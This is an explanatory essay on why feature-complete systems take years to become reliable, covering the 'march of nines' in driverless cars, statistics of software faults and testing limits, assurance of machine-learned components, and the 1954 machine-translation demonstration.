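# Why a feature-complete system can be years away from reliable deployment

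## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Engineers can often take only months to build a prototype that handles the common cases, then spend years making it fail rarely enough to depend on. People call this pattern the demo-to-product gap or the "march of nines", among other names. They cite it to explain why driverless cars came later than their makers forecast, and lately to argue about how soon AI systems will do office work and programming unattended.

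Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, made this claim in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Around 2014, he recalled, a friend at Google's self-driving project, now the company Waymo, took him for a drive around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. He thought the product was very close, but a decade later he was explaining why it had taken so long.

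The story is Karpathy's memory of one drive, and its details vary slightly between tellings. Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025) reports an earlier telling, from a talk in June 2025, in which the ride happened in 2013, took about thirty minutes on highways and streets, and needed no intervention. Wang's notes on the same talk, in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), give the year as 2014. The exact year matters much less than what counts as the start and end of the wait. Karpathy objected to both ends of Patel's "decade". He said that a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986, and that the job isn't done yet by his standard, which is that people no longer need a driving licence.

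He explains the ten-year wait after a perfect ride by the march of nines. A demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second, 99.9% is the third, and so on. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work," and that in about five years at Tesla the team got through two or perhaps three; he wasn't sure which. If those numbers are right, each nine takes between 20 months and two and a half years, and five more after the first would take eight to twelve years.

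Karpathy limited the claim to work where failure can do serious harm. He included driving and production software, where a mistake may leak millions of people's personal records. He excluded most "vibe coding", in which someone has an AI model write a casual program and doesn't much mind if it breaks.

### Demonstrations, features and nines

A demonstration, or demo, shows a system handling cases that its builders chose or could foresee. Karpathy trusts a demo least when someone has prepared it for the viewer, and somewhat more when the viewer can interact with it, because the builders then no longer pick every case. Wang recorded Karpathy's slogan for the difference between a demo and a product: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In the programming language Python, `any()` returns true if at least one item on a list is true, and `all()` only if every item is.

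No product works every time, so the slogan is too strict. A more useful standard is deployable reliability, meaning a failure rate low enough that the system can run without a person checking each action. That rate depends on what the system is used for and how bad a failure would be. A program that suggests film titles can be wrong half the time. The rate also depends on the operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and tasks in which the owner allows the system to run. The same driving software may be reliable enough for a dry suburb at 25 miles an hour but far too unreliable for a motorway in snow.

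A system is feature-complete when every intended function exists and works at least some of the time. This stage falls between the demo and the deployable system, and it causes much of the confusion. Tesla used the phrase for its driving software in 2019. A car that can merge, park, stop at lights and turn left across traffic may be feature-complete even if it fails at one left turn in twenty, because the term doesn't indicate how often anything fails.

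A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. If *p* is the share of attempts that fail, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and 99.5% is about 2.3. Out of 1,000 attempts, going from one nine to two removes 90 failures, the next nine removes 9, and the one after that removes 0.9. So even in Karpathy's version of the claim, where every nine takes the same amount of work, the work per avoided failure rises tenfold with each nine.

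### 99.9% of what?

A success rate is meaningful only when its unit is specified. If a driverless car is 99.9% reliable per trip, it fails on one trip in a thousand. The same percentage per mile or per hour would mean a different level of reliability.

Comparing them requires the length of a trip. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from California regulatory data that Waymo's rides there averaged 4.25 miles with a passenger aboard in the third quarter of 2026. We assume that such a ride takes fifteen minutes, which is 17 miles an hour, and that the fleet makes 500,000 trips a week. Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* put Waymo's service at nearly that many in March 2026, across ten cities.

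| 99.9% success per | Average distance between failures | One car making two trips a day | A fleet making 500,000 trips a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| trip | 1,000 trips | one failure in 500 days | 500 failures a week |
| mile | 1,000 miles, or about 235 trips | one in 118 days | about 2,125 a week |
| hour | 1,000 hours, or 4,000 trips | one in 2,000 days | 125 a week |

The owner of the single car in the top row would call it dependable, because a failure every 16 months is less trouble than most cars give. The fleet's operator runs identical software and has 500 failed trips a week, or three an hour around the clock. To cut that to one a week, the operator needs 99.9998% reliability per trip, which is 5.7 nines. If the fleet grows tenfold, it needs one more nine just to keep the number of failures the same.

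The per-mile row also leaves out miles driven without passengers. These made up 47.9% of Waymo's California miles by Hubbard's figures, and including them would nearly double the weekly failure count, to about 4,100.

The definition of failure affects the reliability figure even more than the unit does. In that quarter, Waymo's cars completed 4.08 million rides over 33.3 million miles. They stopped for help from remote staff about four times per 100 rides and had 201 collisions, including minor contact. If every request for help counts as a failure, the service is about 96% reliable per ride, or 1.4 nines. If only collisions count, it is about 99.995% reliable per ride, or 4.3 nines, and reaches 5.2 nines per mile. The designers may have intended the cars to stop for advice, so counting those stops as failures would be harsh. Still, depending on the definition and unit, the same data support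 any of these figures, from 1.4 to 5.2 nines.

Reliability figures for human drivers also depend on the unit and the kind of failure counted. *The March of Nines*, an essay on the technology blog The Technium, gives one injury collision per million miles and one death per 100 million, or six and eight nines per mile. Patel gave a third figure of one mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. Those two intervals match only for someone who drives 57,000 miles a year, which is closer to a long-haul trucker's mileage than a commuter's. Measuring reliability per 4.25-mile trip instead of per mile lowers any of these figures by about 0.6 of a nine. It lowers a machine's figure by the same amount, so the two can still be compared as long as both use the same unit and count the same kind of failure.

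Karpathy gave no unit for his nines. His two or three nines at Tesla might be per trip, per mile or per manoeuvre, and nobody can check them without knowing which.

### Older versions

Programmers were making similar complaints long before anyone applied them to cars. The best known is the ninety-ninety rule, which jokingly adds up to 180%: the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. Bentley's *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* printed it in September 1985, among dozens of maxims sent in by readers of his magazine column, and credited it to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs. Bentley called it the "Rule of Credibility", a name that did not stick, according to the hacker glossary entry *Ninety-Ninety Rule*. He told readers to take all the sayings with a grain of salt and warned that the name beside a rule was usually that of the person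 who had sent it to him. The rule is a witty summary of experience, and nobody measured its percentages.

Cargill's maxim also describes a slightly different problem, because his last 10% is code that nobody has written yet, so his project is not feature-complete. The march of nines starts later, when all the code exists and some of it fails. Another maxim in Bentley's column, H. H. Williams's "If a system doesn't have to be reliable, it can do anything else," is closer to that later problem.

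Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) how much more a program costs when it must work beyond its author's own machine. To make it a product that anybody can run, repair and extend, programmers must generalise its inputs, test it against a large bank of cases and document it. The product costs at least three times as much as the original debugged program. To make the program a component of a larger system, they must fit it to exact interfaces, keep it within a budget of memory and time, and test it in combination with the other components, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The component also costs at least three times as much as the original. A program that has to be both costs nine times as much.

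The nine comes from multiplying three by three, which assumes that the two kinds of work don't overlap. Brooks offered each three as an estimate, and explicitly called the first "a rule of thumb". He based them on his own work on OS/360 and conversations with other managers of large projects, and in the preface he describes the book as essentially a personal view. Two decades later he repeated the ninefold figure in *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, where he classed such statements as generalisations from experience and pointed out that most of them could be tested. A good part of the ninefold cost goes on manuals and interfaces, so the figure covers the work of making software usable by strangers, and reliability is only one part of that.

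A less famous remark in the same book is closer to Karpathy's. Brooks wrote that debugging has "a linear convergence, or worse", though people somehow expect a quadratic one. In numerical mathematics, linear convergence means that each round of work cuts the error by a constant factor, and quadratic convergence means that each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Read that way, the programmers Brooks knew expected to go from one nine to two, then four, then eight, but gained one nine per round at best. This is the pattern Karpathy calls the march of nines, which Brooks described fifty years earlier, again without data.

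### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase combines three claims: that a demo is weak evidence of reliability, that each further nine of reliability takes at least as much work as the last, and that the gap between a demo and reliable deployment is structural. Each claim needs separate evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

A demo is weak evidence of reliability. A car that fails on one ride in ten will still give a visitor a perfect ride nine times out of ten, only slightly less often than a car that fails on one ride in a million. Karpathy's half hour in Palo Alto could therefore hardly help him tell the two cars apart, even if nobody had chosen the route. The ride did rule out a car that fails every few minutes. That is useful to learn early in a technology's development, which is perhaps why demos impress people so much.

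How much work each further nine takes is an empirical question, and people with experience give answers that differ by large factors. The Technium describes the version in which every nine takes equal work as workplace folklore, and adds that some technologists think each nine takes ten times the work of the one before. In the tenfold version, the latest nine always takes more work than all the earlier ones combined. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter by the company's reliability engineers, says an increment of reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one. Those engineers run online services, where much of the money buys spare machines, so it isn't obvious that their ratio applies to a car. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automated summary of a talk, reports Dolgov as saying that the demo is at most 1% of the work and each later nine is ten times harder. The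 summary deserves little weight because elsewhere it equates the early demo with the first 90% of the work. None of these sources plots failures against money or hours. The Technium suggests that the work might grow because more of the same stops helping, and the next nine requires new backup systems, new monitoring or a different organisation.

A gap is structural if it would remain even with good management and ample money, because it comes from how failures are distributed or from the burden of proving them absent. The distribution argument relies on the long tail, the many different rare situations that together cause a large share of the remaining failures. If each is too rare to appear in ordinary testing, builders can't list them in advance, whatever their budget. The rival explanation is that particular teams used poor methods, ran short of money or forecast badly. Brooks gave this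 explanation considerable weight, since he blamed late software largely on schedules that assume all will go well. Karpathy's remarks partly support both explanations. He described pockets of behaviour that need patching one by one after a product is released, but he attributed much of the hype about fast AI timelines to fundraising. Patel asked him whether language models might skip much of the slow part because of their broad general knowledge, and they did not settle the question.

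Each case tests some of these claims better than others. Early machine translation and Tesla mostly test what a demo or a list of working features can predict. Automatic aircraft landing matters for the structural claim because engineers did close that gap. The gap could still have been structural if closing it took long proof within a narrow operating domain. Cruise's history has more to do with the consequences of a single rare failure than with the work needed to add a nine of reliability. Measuring that work requires counts of failures over long use, and commercial software is the natural place to look for them because it runs on many customers' machines for years.

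## Commercial and life-critical software: how faults are distributed and what testing can prove

By the early 1980s IBM had years of failure reports from customers who ran the same programs on many machines. Edward Adams analyzed the reports for nine of the company's most widely used products and published the results in 1984. The products included the mainframe operating system MVS, a Cobol compiler, and the database system IMS. All were finished and on sale, so his data cover the stage after a system is feature-complete.

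A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is what a user sees when some input reaches the mistake. One fault can cause thousands of failures or none. Adams estimated how long one customer would have to run a program, on average, before a given fault caused trouble, and he sorted the faults into eight classes by this mean time to failure. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprinted his results. These are the averages over the nine products:

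| Mean time for one user to meet the fault | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each class's share of the faults multiplied by its failure rate (one divided by the time), scaled to total 100%. A third of the faults were so rare that a single customer would encounter each one about once in 5,000 years. The two classes with the highest failure rates contained only 1.4% of the faults but caused 53.7% of the failures.

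If 5,000 customers each run a program for one year, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running time, the rarest class, will appear about once among them. No test laboratory of the period could accumulate that much running time.

Adams estimated the percentages with a model that treats failures as a random process in which every fault has its own rate. The estimates were similar for all nine products, with between 31.2% and 34.3% of faults in the rarest class. Cobb and Mills found this remarkable in such different programs. The model may account for some of the similarity, but probably not all of it.

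Removing the sixth of the faults that cause failures most often would cut the failure rate tenfold, adding one nine of reliability. Another tenfold cut would require removing nearly half of all the faults, and these would be harder to find because each one so rarely causes a failure.

Faults also cluster by location in the code. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, a study of two releases of a major commercial system, found that a very small number of modules contained most of the faults discovered in operation. This helps engineers decide where to look, but it doesn't help much with the long tail of errors that appear only after release. According to *Research Report: Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software*, these errors can together cause a significant rate of failure.

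### When a rare fault is better left alone

Adams wanted to know which fixes were worth installing. IBM sent out fixes for known faults, and a customer could install them all in advance (preventive service) or wait until a fault caused trouble (corrective service). Installing a fix takes work, and the fix can contain a design error. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from fixing a relatively small number of faults that cause frequent failures, which users find early in a product's life. For most faults found after a program has had hundreds of months of use, the typical customer does better to install a fix only if the fault causes trouble.

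Repairing a rare fault can cause more failures than it prevents. Fixing a fault that strikes a customer once every 5,000 years on average prevents 0.0002 failures a year. If the fix has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of introducing a fault that strikes every five years, it adds an average of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 failures a year, ten times what it prevents. For a fault that strikes every 1.58 years, a fix prevents 0.63 failures a year, which clearly justifies the same risk.

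Cobb and Mills add that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix other failures. This would strengthen the case for leaving rare faults alone, but that case holds even if repairs are much less risky than this finding suggests.

Cobb and Mills argued that coverage testing, in which the tester tries to exercise every path through the code, is as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does. Given Adams's distribution, 61.6% of the repair budget would go to faults that cause 2.9% of failures. They preferred usage testing, which draws test cases at random in proportion to how often users will do each thing. By their calculation, it is 21 times as effective as coverage testing at lengthening the time between failures.

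This analysis weights all failures equally, which is reasonable for a compiler. But if a rare fault can bring down an aircraft, the aircraft's owner can't dismiss it just because it causes a tiny share of incidents. Usage testing will also miss most of the faults in the rarest class, since it finds them about as rarely as users do.

### How fast reliability can grow

Adams's shares describe how faults are distributed, but they don't directly give a program's failure rate after users have run it for a while and programmers have fixed the faults that appeared. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived an upper limit on that rate from very little information.

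Take one fault that causes failures at random at rate *r* per hour, and suppose that programmers repair it the first time it shows itself. The probability that it survives *t* hours of use is e^(−rt). While it survives it adds *r* to the program's failure rate, and afterwards it adds nothing. Its expected contribution after *t* hours is therefore

r × e^(−rt).

A frequent fault has a large *r* but has almost certainly gone by then. A very rare one is probably still there but hardly matters. Somewhere between them lies the worst case, and calculus finds it. The derivative of the contribution with respect to *r* is e^(−rt)(1 − rt), which equals zero when r = 1/t. Putting that rate back into the expression gives 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate. If the program began with *N* faults, their contributions add, and the expected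 failure rate after *t* hours is at most

N/(et).

For a program with 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 1,000), or 0.037 failures an hour. The mean time to failure is then at least 27 hours. After 10,000 hours of use, it is at least 272 hours. The limit is inversely proportional to *t*, so lowering it enough to add another nine of reliability means multiplying the total hours of use by ten.

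An engineer can apply the formula without observing any failures, using only an estimate of *N* at release, perhaps based on the length of the program. The bound is pessimistic because a program reaches it only if all its faults have the same rate and that rate equals 1/t. Such a program would reach the bound once and then improve very fast. If each of the 100 faults causes a failure once in 1,000 hours on average, the mean time to failure is 27 hours after 1,000 hours of use but about 220,000 hours after 10,000.

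Real programs don't improve like that, because their faults have widely different failure rates. Each tenfold increase in use removes one band of faults and leaves almost all the rarer ones. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if equal numbers of faults fall in every tenfold band of failure rates, reliability grows exactly in proportion to use. Adams's faults are concentrated in the rarer bands, so reliability grows even more slowly for a long time. The next table applies his shares to a product with 1,000 faults. The years are the combined use of all customers, and every customer is assumed to receive each repair immediately.

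| Combined use | Expected failures per machine per year | Bishop-Bloomfield limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.4 | no limit |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 37 |
| 100 years | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 years | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 years | 0.009 | 0.037 |

Going from 10 to 100 years of use makes this product only about three times as reliable, and going from 100 to 1,000 makes it five times as reliable. The last step brings a much larger gain, but mainly because Adams's table has no class of faults rarer than one failure per 5,000 years of use. If the product has rarer faults than that, the gain is smaller.

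The derivation depends on three assumptions: removing one fault leaves the rates of the others unchanged, people go on using the software in the same way, and programmers find and correctly repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. The third is the most doubtful, given what Adams found about repairs. Bishop and Bloomfield answer that the same limit applies to a fault introduced by a bad repair, counted from the date of the repair. After long enough use, it contributes about as much as the fault it replaced would have. This argument holds if bad repairs are occasional. If every repair had an even chance of adding a fault, the original 100 faults would lead to a total of 200 in the long run (100 + 50 + 25 and so on), and the bound would double.

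If programmers need to see a fault cause *d* failures before they can find it, the bound also becomes *d* times as high. A change in use is worse, because how reliably a program ran in one mode may be almost no guide to how it will run in another. When users start a new kind of work, that part of the program has effectively no usage time, and the failure rate can jump before it starts falling again.

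Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of records. The cleanest came from an experiment in which testers fed random inputs to three versions of a program and repaired 31 distinct faults. Most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required, and the largest shortfall came from a fault that a repair had introduced. In two industrial data sets, the intervals varied widely and sometimes fell below the bound, probably because the pattern of use kept changing. In records from a telephone exchange, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the bound, then fell after long use, apparently when new exchanges with different configurations came into service.

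The evidence supports the bound as a long-run guide for mass-produced systems with fairly steady use. But for two of the industrial data sets and the telephone exchange, the number of faults was guessed to be one and a half times the number already known. The guess is reasonable, but it could make the bound fit better than it should.

By also using the measured initial failure rate, Bishop and Bloomfield predicted to within a factor of three how the exchange would improve from about one failure a day to one a year. They later tightened the theory in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, starting from the finding that fault rates tend to follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, they extended the theory from failure rates to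 the probability of running for a given time without failure.

The theory also shows that reliability would stop growing if a program had infinitely many infinitely small faults, because no repair would noticeably lower the failure rate. With any finite number of faults, reliability must eventually grow. Which case better describes a program's long tail of faults over the years that matter depends on the program.

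### Three over p

Growth models estimate reliability while the software is changing. A simpler approach is to stop changing it, run it for a long time and see whether it fails.

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. To have 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that software whose failure probability is exactly *p* would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/p, and since ln(20) is 2.996, the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. The same holds for hours if *p* is a failure rate per hour.

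For 99.9% reliability, this means 3,000 clean trials, which is often practical. For one failure in a billion hours, a common target for systems that could kill many people, it means three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. If the software fails once, the same confidence requires 4.7 billion hours in total, or about 540,000 years, assuming nobody repairs it.

Excellent software takes as long to test as software that barely meets the target. Even a perfect program needs three billion hours of testing, because the tester doesn't know it is perfect. RAND researchers later applied this reasoning to driverless cars, counting miles instead of hours.

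### Two verdicts from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center asked whether any statistical method could avoid the problem. They had aircraft control in mind, and called a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. Their main example had to run for ten hours with a failure probability of one in a billion. That is about one failure in ten billion hours, ten times stricter than one in a billion hours. They calculated that even a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

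Reliability growth models extrapolate from faults already repaired, but for six programs from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli found that this approach would still take impractically long. In one program, six successive bug removals had reduced the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli generously assumed that each later repair would cut the failure rate by the same factor, about four. Reaching the target would then require removing 23 bugs. But programmers can't remove a bug until it causes a failure, and the wait for the 23rd alone would average 340,000 years. This matches the 3/p figure only by coincidence. Across the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

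They found one partial exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly, because years of operation then fit into a short test. Testing a system that gets one input a day would take only 1.32 years at a tenth of a second per test. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time. Slower systems also tend to do more work on each input, and someone has to check whether each answer was right.

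Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Independence is the only part of that calculation that is hard to measure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. This may well be because different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard.

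The versions in that experiment were not very reliable, failing on average seven times in 10,000 inputs. Better versions might fail more independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody could find out. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers, still assuming independence, would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about a thousand.

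They concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding reliability requirement or give up on confirming reliability by experiment. "Neither option is very appealing," they wrote. Ultrareliable software may exist, but their argument shows that a test of practical length can't distinguish it from software that is merely good.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run another *s* hours without one is t/(t + s). When *s* equals *t*, this is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give only an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion first.

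Anyone who knows a program well can start from a better opinion than that. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of such knowledge, including growth models, calculations from a system's structure and a record of good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these sources could justify claims of higher reliability, but not nearly as high as the most demanding requirements. They also discussed what the field called heroic debugging, in which the ratio of testing time to the resulting time between failures keeps rising. Bishop and Bloomfield later cited this as the pattern to expect, at least for a while, from a program with very many small faults.

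### Getting round the limit

If someone formally proves that a program does what its specification requires for every input, nobody needs to estimate its reliability by testing a sample of inputs. Cobb and Mills argued for a version of this in which engineers reason through each part of a program on paper. They reported two to five later fixes per thousand lines of code with this method, compared with 10 to 30 when programmers relied on debugging. Their best example is the 63,000-line software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, which had millions of users over more than six years without a reported failure.

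They were promoting the method and chose which projects to present. In one project, testers ran 989 cases on a 12,000-line research program and certified it as 99.78% reliable, which is about 2.7 nines and close to what the 3/p rule allows for that many cases. Any confidence beyond what the tests measured had to come from trust in the proofs. People make mistakes in proofs, and a correct proof doesn't help if the specification leaves out the situation that causes the accident.

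Simpler designs help by reducing *N*, the number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield saw their formula as a numerical justification for safety standards that restrict complexity, because halving *N* halves the bound on the failure rate. Simplicity alone isn't enough for a life-critical system. Even with *N* = 1, it would take 42,000 years of use to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion hours. The time required becomes manageable only if there is good reason to think that the program probably contains no fault at all. With one chance in a thousand of a single fault, the bound reaches the target after 42 years, or after five months on 100 machines.

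Engineers use this idea in systems with two channels, where a complex program does the main work and a much simpler one can step in. They multiply the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. They don't have to assume that the channels fail independently, as the voting versions were wrongly assumed to do, because a flaw either exists in the simple channel or doesn't, regardless of when the complex one fails. Somebody still has to justify a number for the probability of imperfection, which is a judgement about a design and a proof and can't be read directly from test results.

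In practice, regulators rely heavily on evidence from the development process. Safety standards prescribe reviews, tests and restrictions on how programmers write code, in the belief that careful work produces few faults. That belief is plausible, but it doesn't yield a failure rate. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, objected to giving up on numbers altogether. British safety practice asks developers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and he argues that measuring software reliability is important in showing that they have. He demonstrates that such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case. He doesn't expect standards to require it, because it won't be practical in every case, so developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His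 argument and Butler and Finelli's can both be right, since much useful software has targets of one failure in ten thousand or a hundred thousand hours.

Running many copies in parallel is the reply that mass production has strengthened most. Butler and Finelli thought that testers of expensive fault-tolerant systems could rarely afford more than ten copies. The Wheelwriter had millions of users. If a million machines each ran for 200 hours a year, customers would accumulate 1.2 billion hours of use in six years. If there were truly no failures in that time, the 3/p rule would support a failure rate below about one in 400 million hours at 95% confidence, which is well inside Butler and Finelli's ultrareliable range.

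The main weakness of this evidence is that failures go unreported, since many people whose typewriter misbehaves will switch it off and on again without telling IBM. Hours from different copies also count only if they cover the variety of conditions the software will meet. A million identical machines doing the same easy job provide little evidence about how the software would handle a hard one. The evidence also arrives only after release. Typewriter owners can safely supply the billion hours, but the first passengers on a new aircraft have to board before those hours have been accumulated.

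The 3/p rule applies to one fixed program, so the count of test hours restarts with each release. A company that ships a new version every month never accumulates many years on any of them. Engineers can argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence intact, and they are often right, but test hours alone can't establish this. The argument also depends on understanding the code and the change.

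### When the software is trained

Most of this work concerned programs that people write line by line. A machine-learned component, such as the neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera image, learns its behaviour from examples. The 3/p rule applies to it unchanged, because the rule treats software as a black box. The growth bound applies less well. Developers usually correct a network by training it on more examples, which can change its response to inputs it used to handle correctly. This breaks the assumption that removing one fault doesn't affect the others, and it isn't clear what *N* would count.

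Before anyone could prove a pedestrian detector correct, they would need an exact specification of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Developers train neural networks to detect pedestrians largely because they can't write such a specification.

Traditional assurance of a critical component requires almost complete understanding of its behaviour. In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. They recommend trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, some conventionally engineered, that can catch its mistakes. This resembles the two-channel design, and it works best where the simple channel can measure what it needs directly. A system that checks a driverless car has to locate other vehicles, and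 it generally needs machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using diverse components and narrowly defined operating domains to reduce the trust placed in that second learned part. However, two networks trained on similar pictures may miss the same pedestrian. To show that they rarely do, a tester would have to measure their joint failures, as Butler and Finelli required of programs written by separate teams.

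## Machine translation: the 1954 demonstration and the decades after it

Language is another thing people handle easily but can't specify exactly. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. One came out as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." IBM had built the system with Georgetown University. Hutchins, the field's historian, reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that it had six rules and 250 dictionary entries, many of them only stems or endings. The builders chose the sentences, a little over sixty and mostly about organic chemistry, and the dictionary held only the vocabulary those sentences needed.

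Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be converting meaning between several languages "in important functional areas". This was more careful than the promise people often shorten it to, that translation would be solved in three to five years, and Dostert added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had one rule for every 42 dictionary entries, so he expected each rule to cover about five times as many words as the vocabulary grew. Plumb (1954) wrote on the front page of the New York Times, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the machine could store.

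### One rule on one sentence

Reporters liked a sentence about geometry that begins *vyelyichyina ugla*, "magnitude of angle". The dictionary gave each Russian stem or ending at most two English equivalents, and attached number codes that told the program which rule to apply and what to look for nearby. The word *ugla* went through like this:

1. The program splits *ugla* into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*.
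2. The entry for *ugl-* offers "coal" first and "angle" second. Its code, 121, calls rule 2, under which the program checks the next item for a 221 (take the first equivalent) or a 222 (take the second).
3. The ending *-a* carries 222, so the program chooses "angle".
4. The ending has a code of its own, 131, which calls rule 3. The program checks the item before it for a 23, doesn't find one, and therefore prints "of" ahead of the noun.

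The result is "of angle", which is right. In the coal sentences the word is *uglya*, and the program chose "coal".

*Ugla* and *uglya* are forms of two different Russian words, and they look alike only after the program has cut off their endings. Newsweek described the program as using context to settle an ambiguity, but the program had created this ambiguity itself. The Russian word for "angle" is ambiguous because it also means "corner", a sense the dictionary left out. Given a sentence about the corner of a room, the program would have printed "angle". Rule 2 couldn't have helped, because the ending is the same in both senses.

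The Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears", "constitutes" or "is", among other things. The program's dictionary had only the first two meanings, and the program chose between them using a code attached to the preceding word. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears" because the only sentence that combined his name with this verb said that he appears for work late in the morning. The program would therefore have used "appears" even in a sentence saying that Vladimir is the director.

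If the system had correctly translated all sixty sentences in a random sample from Russian journals, the result would have supported a failure rate below 5%, by the 3/p rule. The sixty sentences in the IBM demonstration gave no basis for estimating the failure rate on other text, because the builders had fitted the dictionary to them. The sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and hardly any places where English needs "the" or "a", which Russian lacks.

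The 1954 program did run, and Hutchins does not call the demonstration a fraud. With more dictionary entries, the program could have translated other chemistry sentences of the same few patterns. The general-interest sentences, which newspapers preferred to print, depended on codes written for the demonstration. The demonstration helped raise money from the CIA, which funded research at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation, initially with about $400,000 over three years and later with nearly $1.5 million. Within months of starting, the enlarged team examined the 1954 coding and dropped it.

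A worse case followed in 1961 at a conference in Teddington, England. A group led by a former Georgetown researcher showed excellent translations from the newspaper Pravda, then refused every request to try another Russian text.

### The box in the pen

In 1951, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appointed the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to survey the prospects of machine translation. By the end of the decade, he thought that most of his colleagues were pursuing an unattainable goal. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) tries to show this with a story about a little boy who finds the toy box he has been looking for. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

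"Pen" here can mean either a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Anyone who knows English picks the second meaning without noticing, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. No grammar or dictionary of the time contained this knowledge about the sizes of things.

Showing the machine more of the text doesn't supply this knowledge either. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought that enough neighbouring words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge to those words. Lists of associated words fail too, because "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" means a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second.

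A programmer could add a rule for boxes in pens, but Bar-Hillel expected the machine to fail on the next example. When his colleagues asked why they couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge, he thought this meant giving it a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would be too small because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer do the same.

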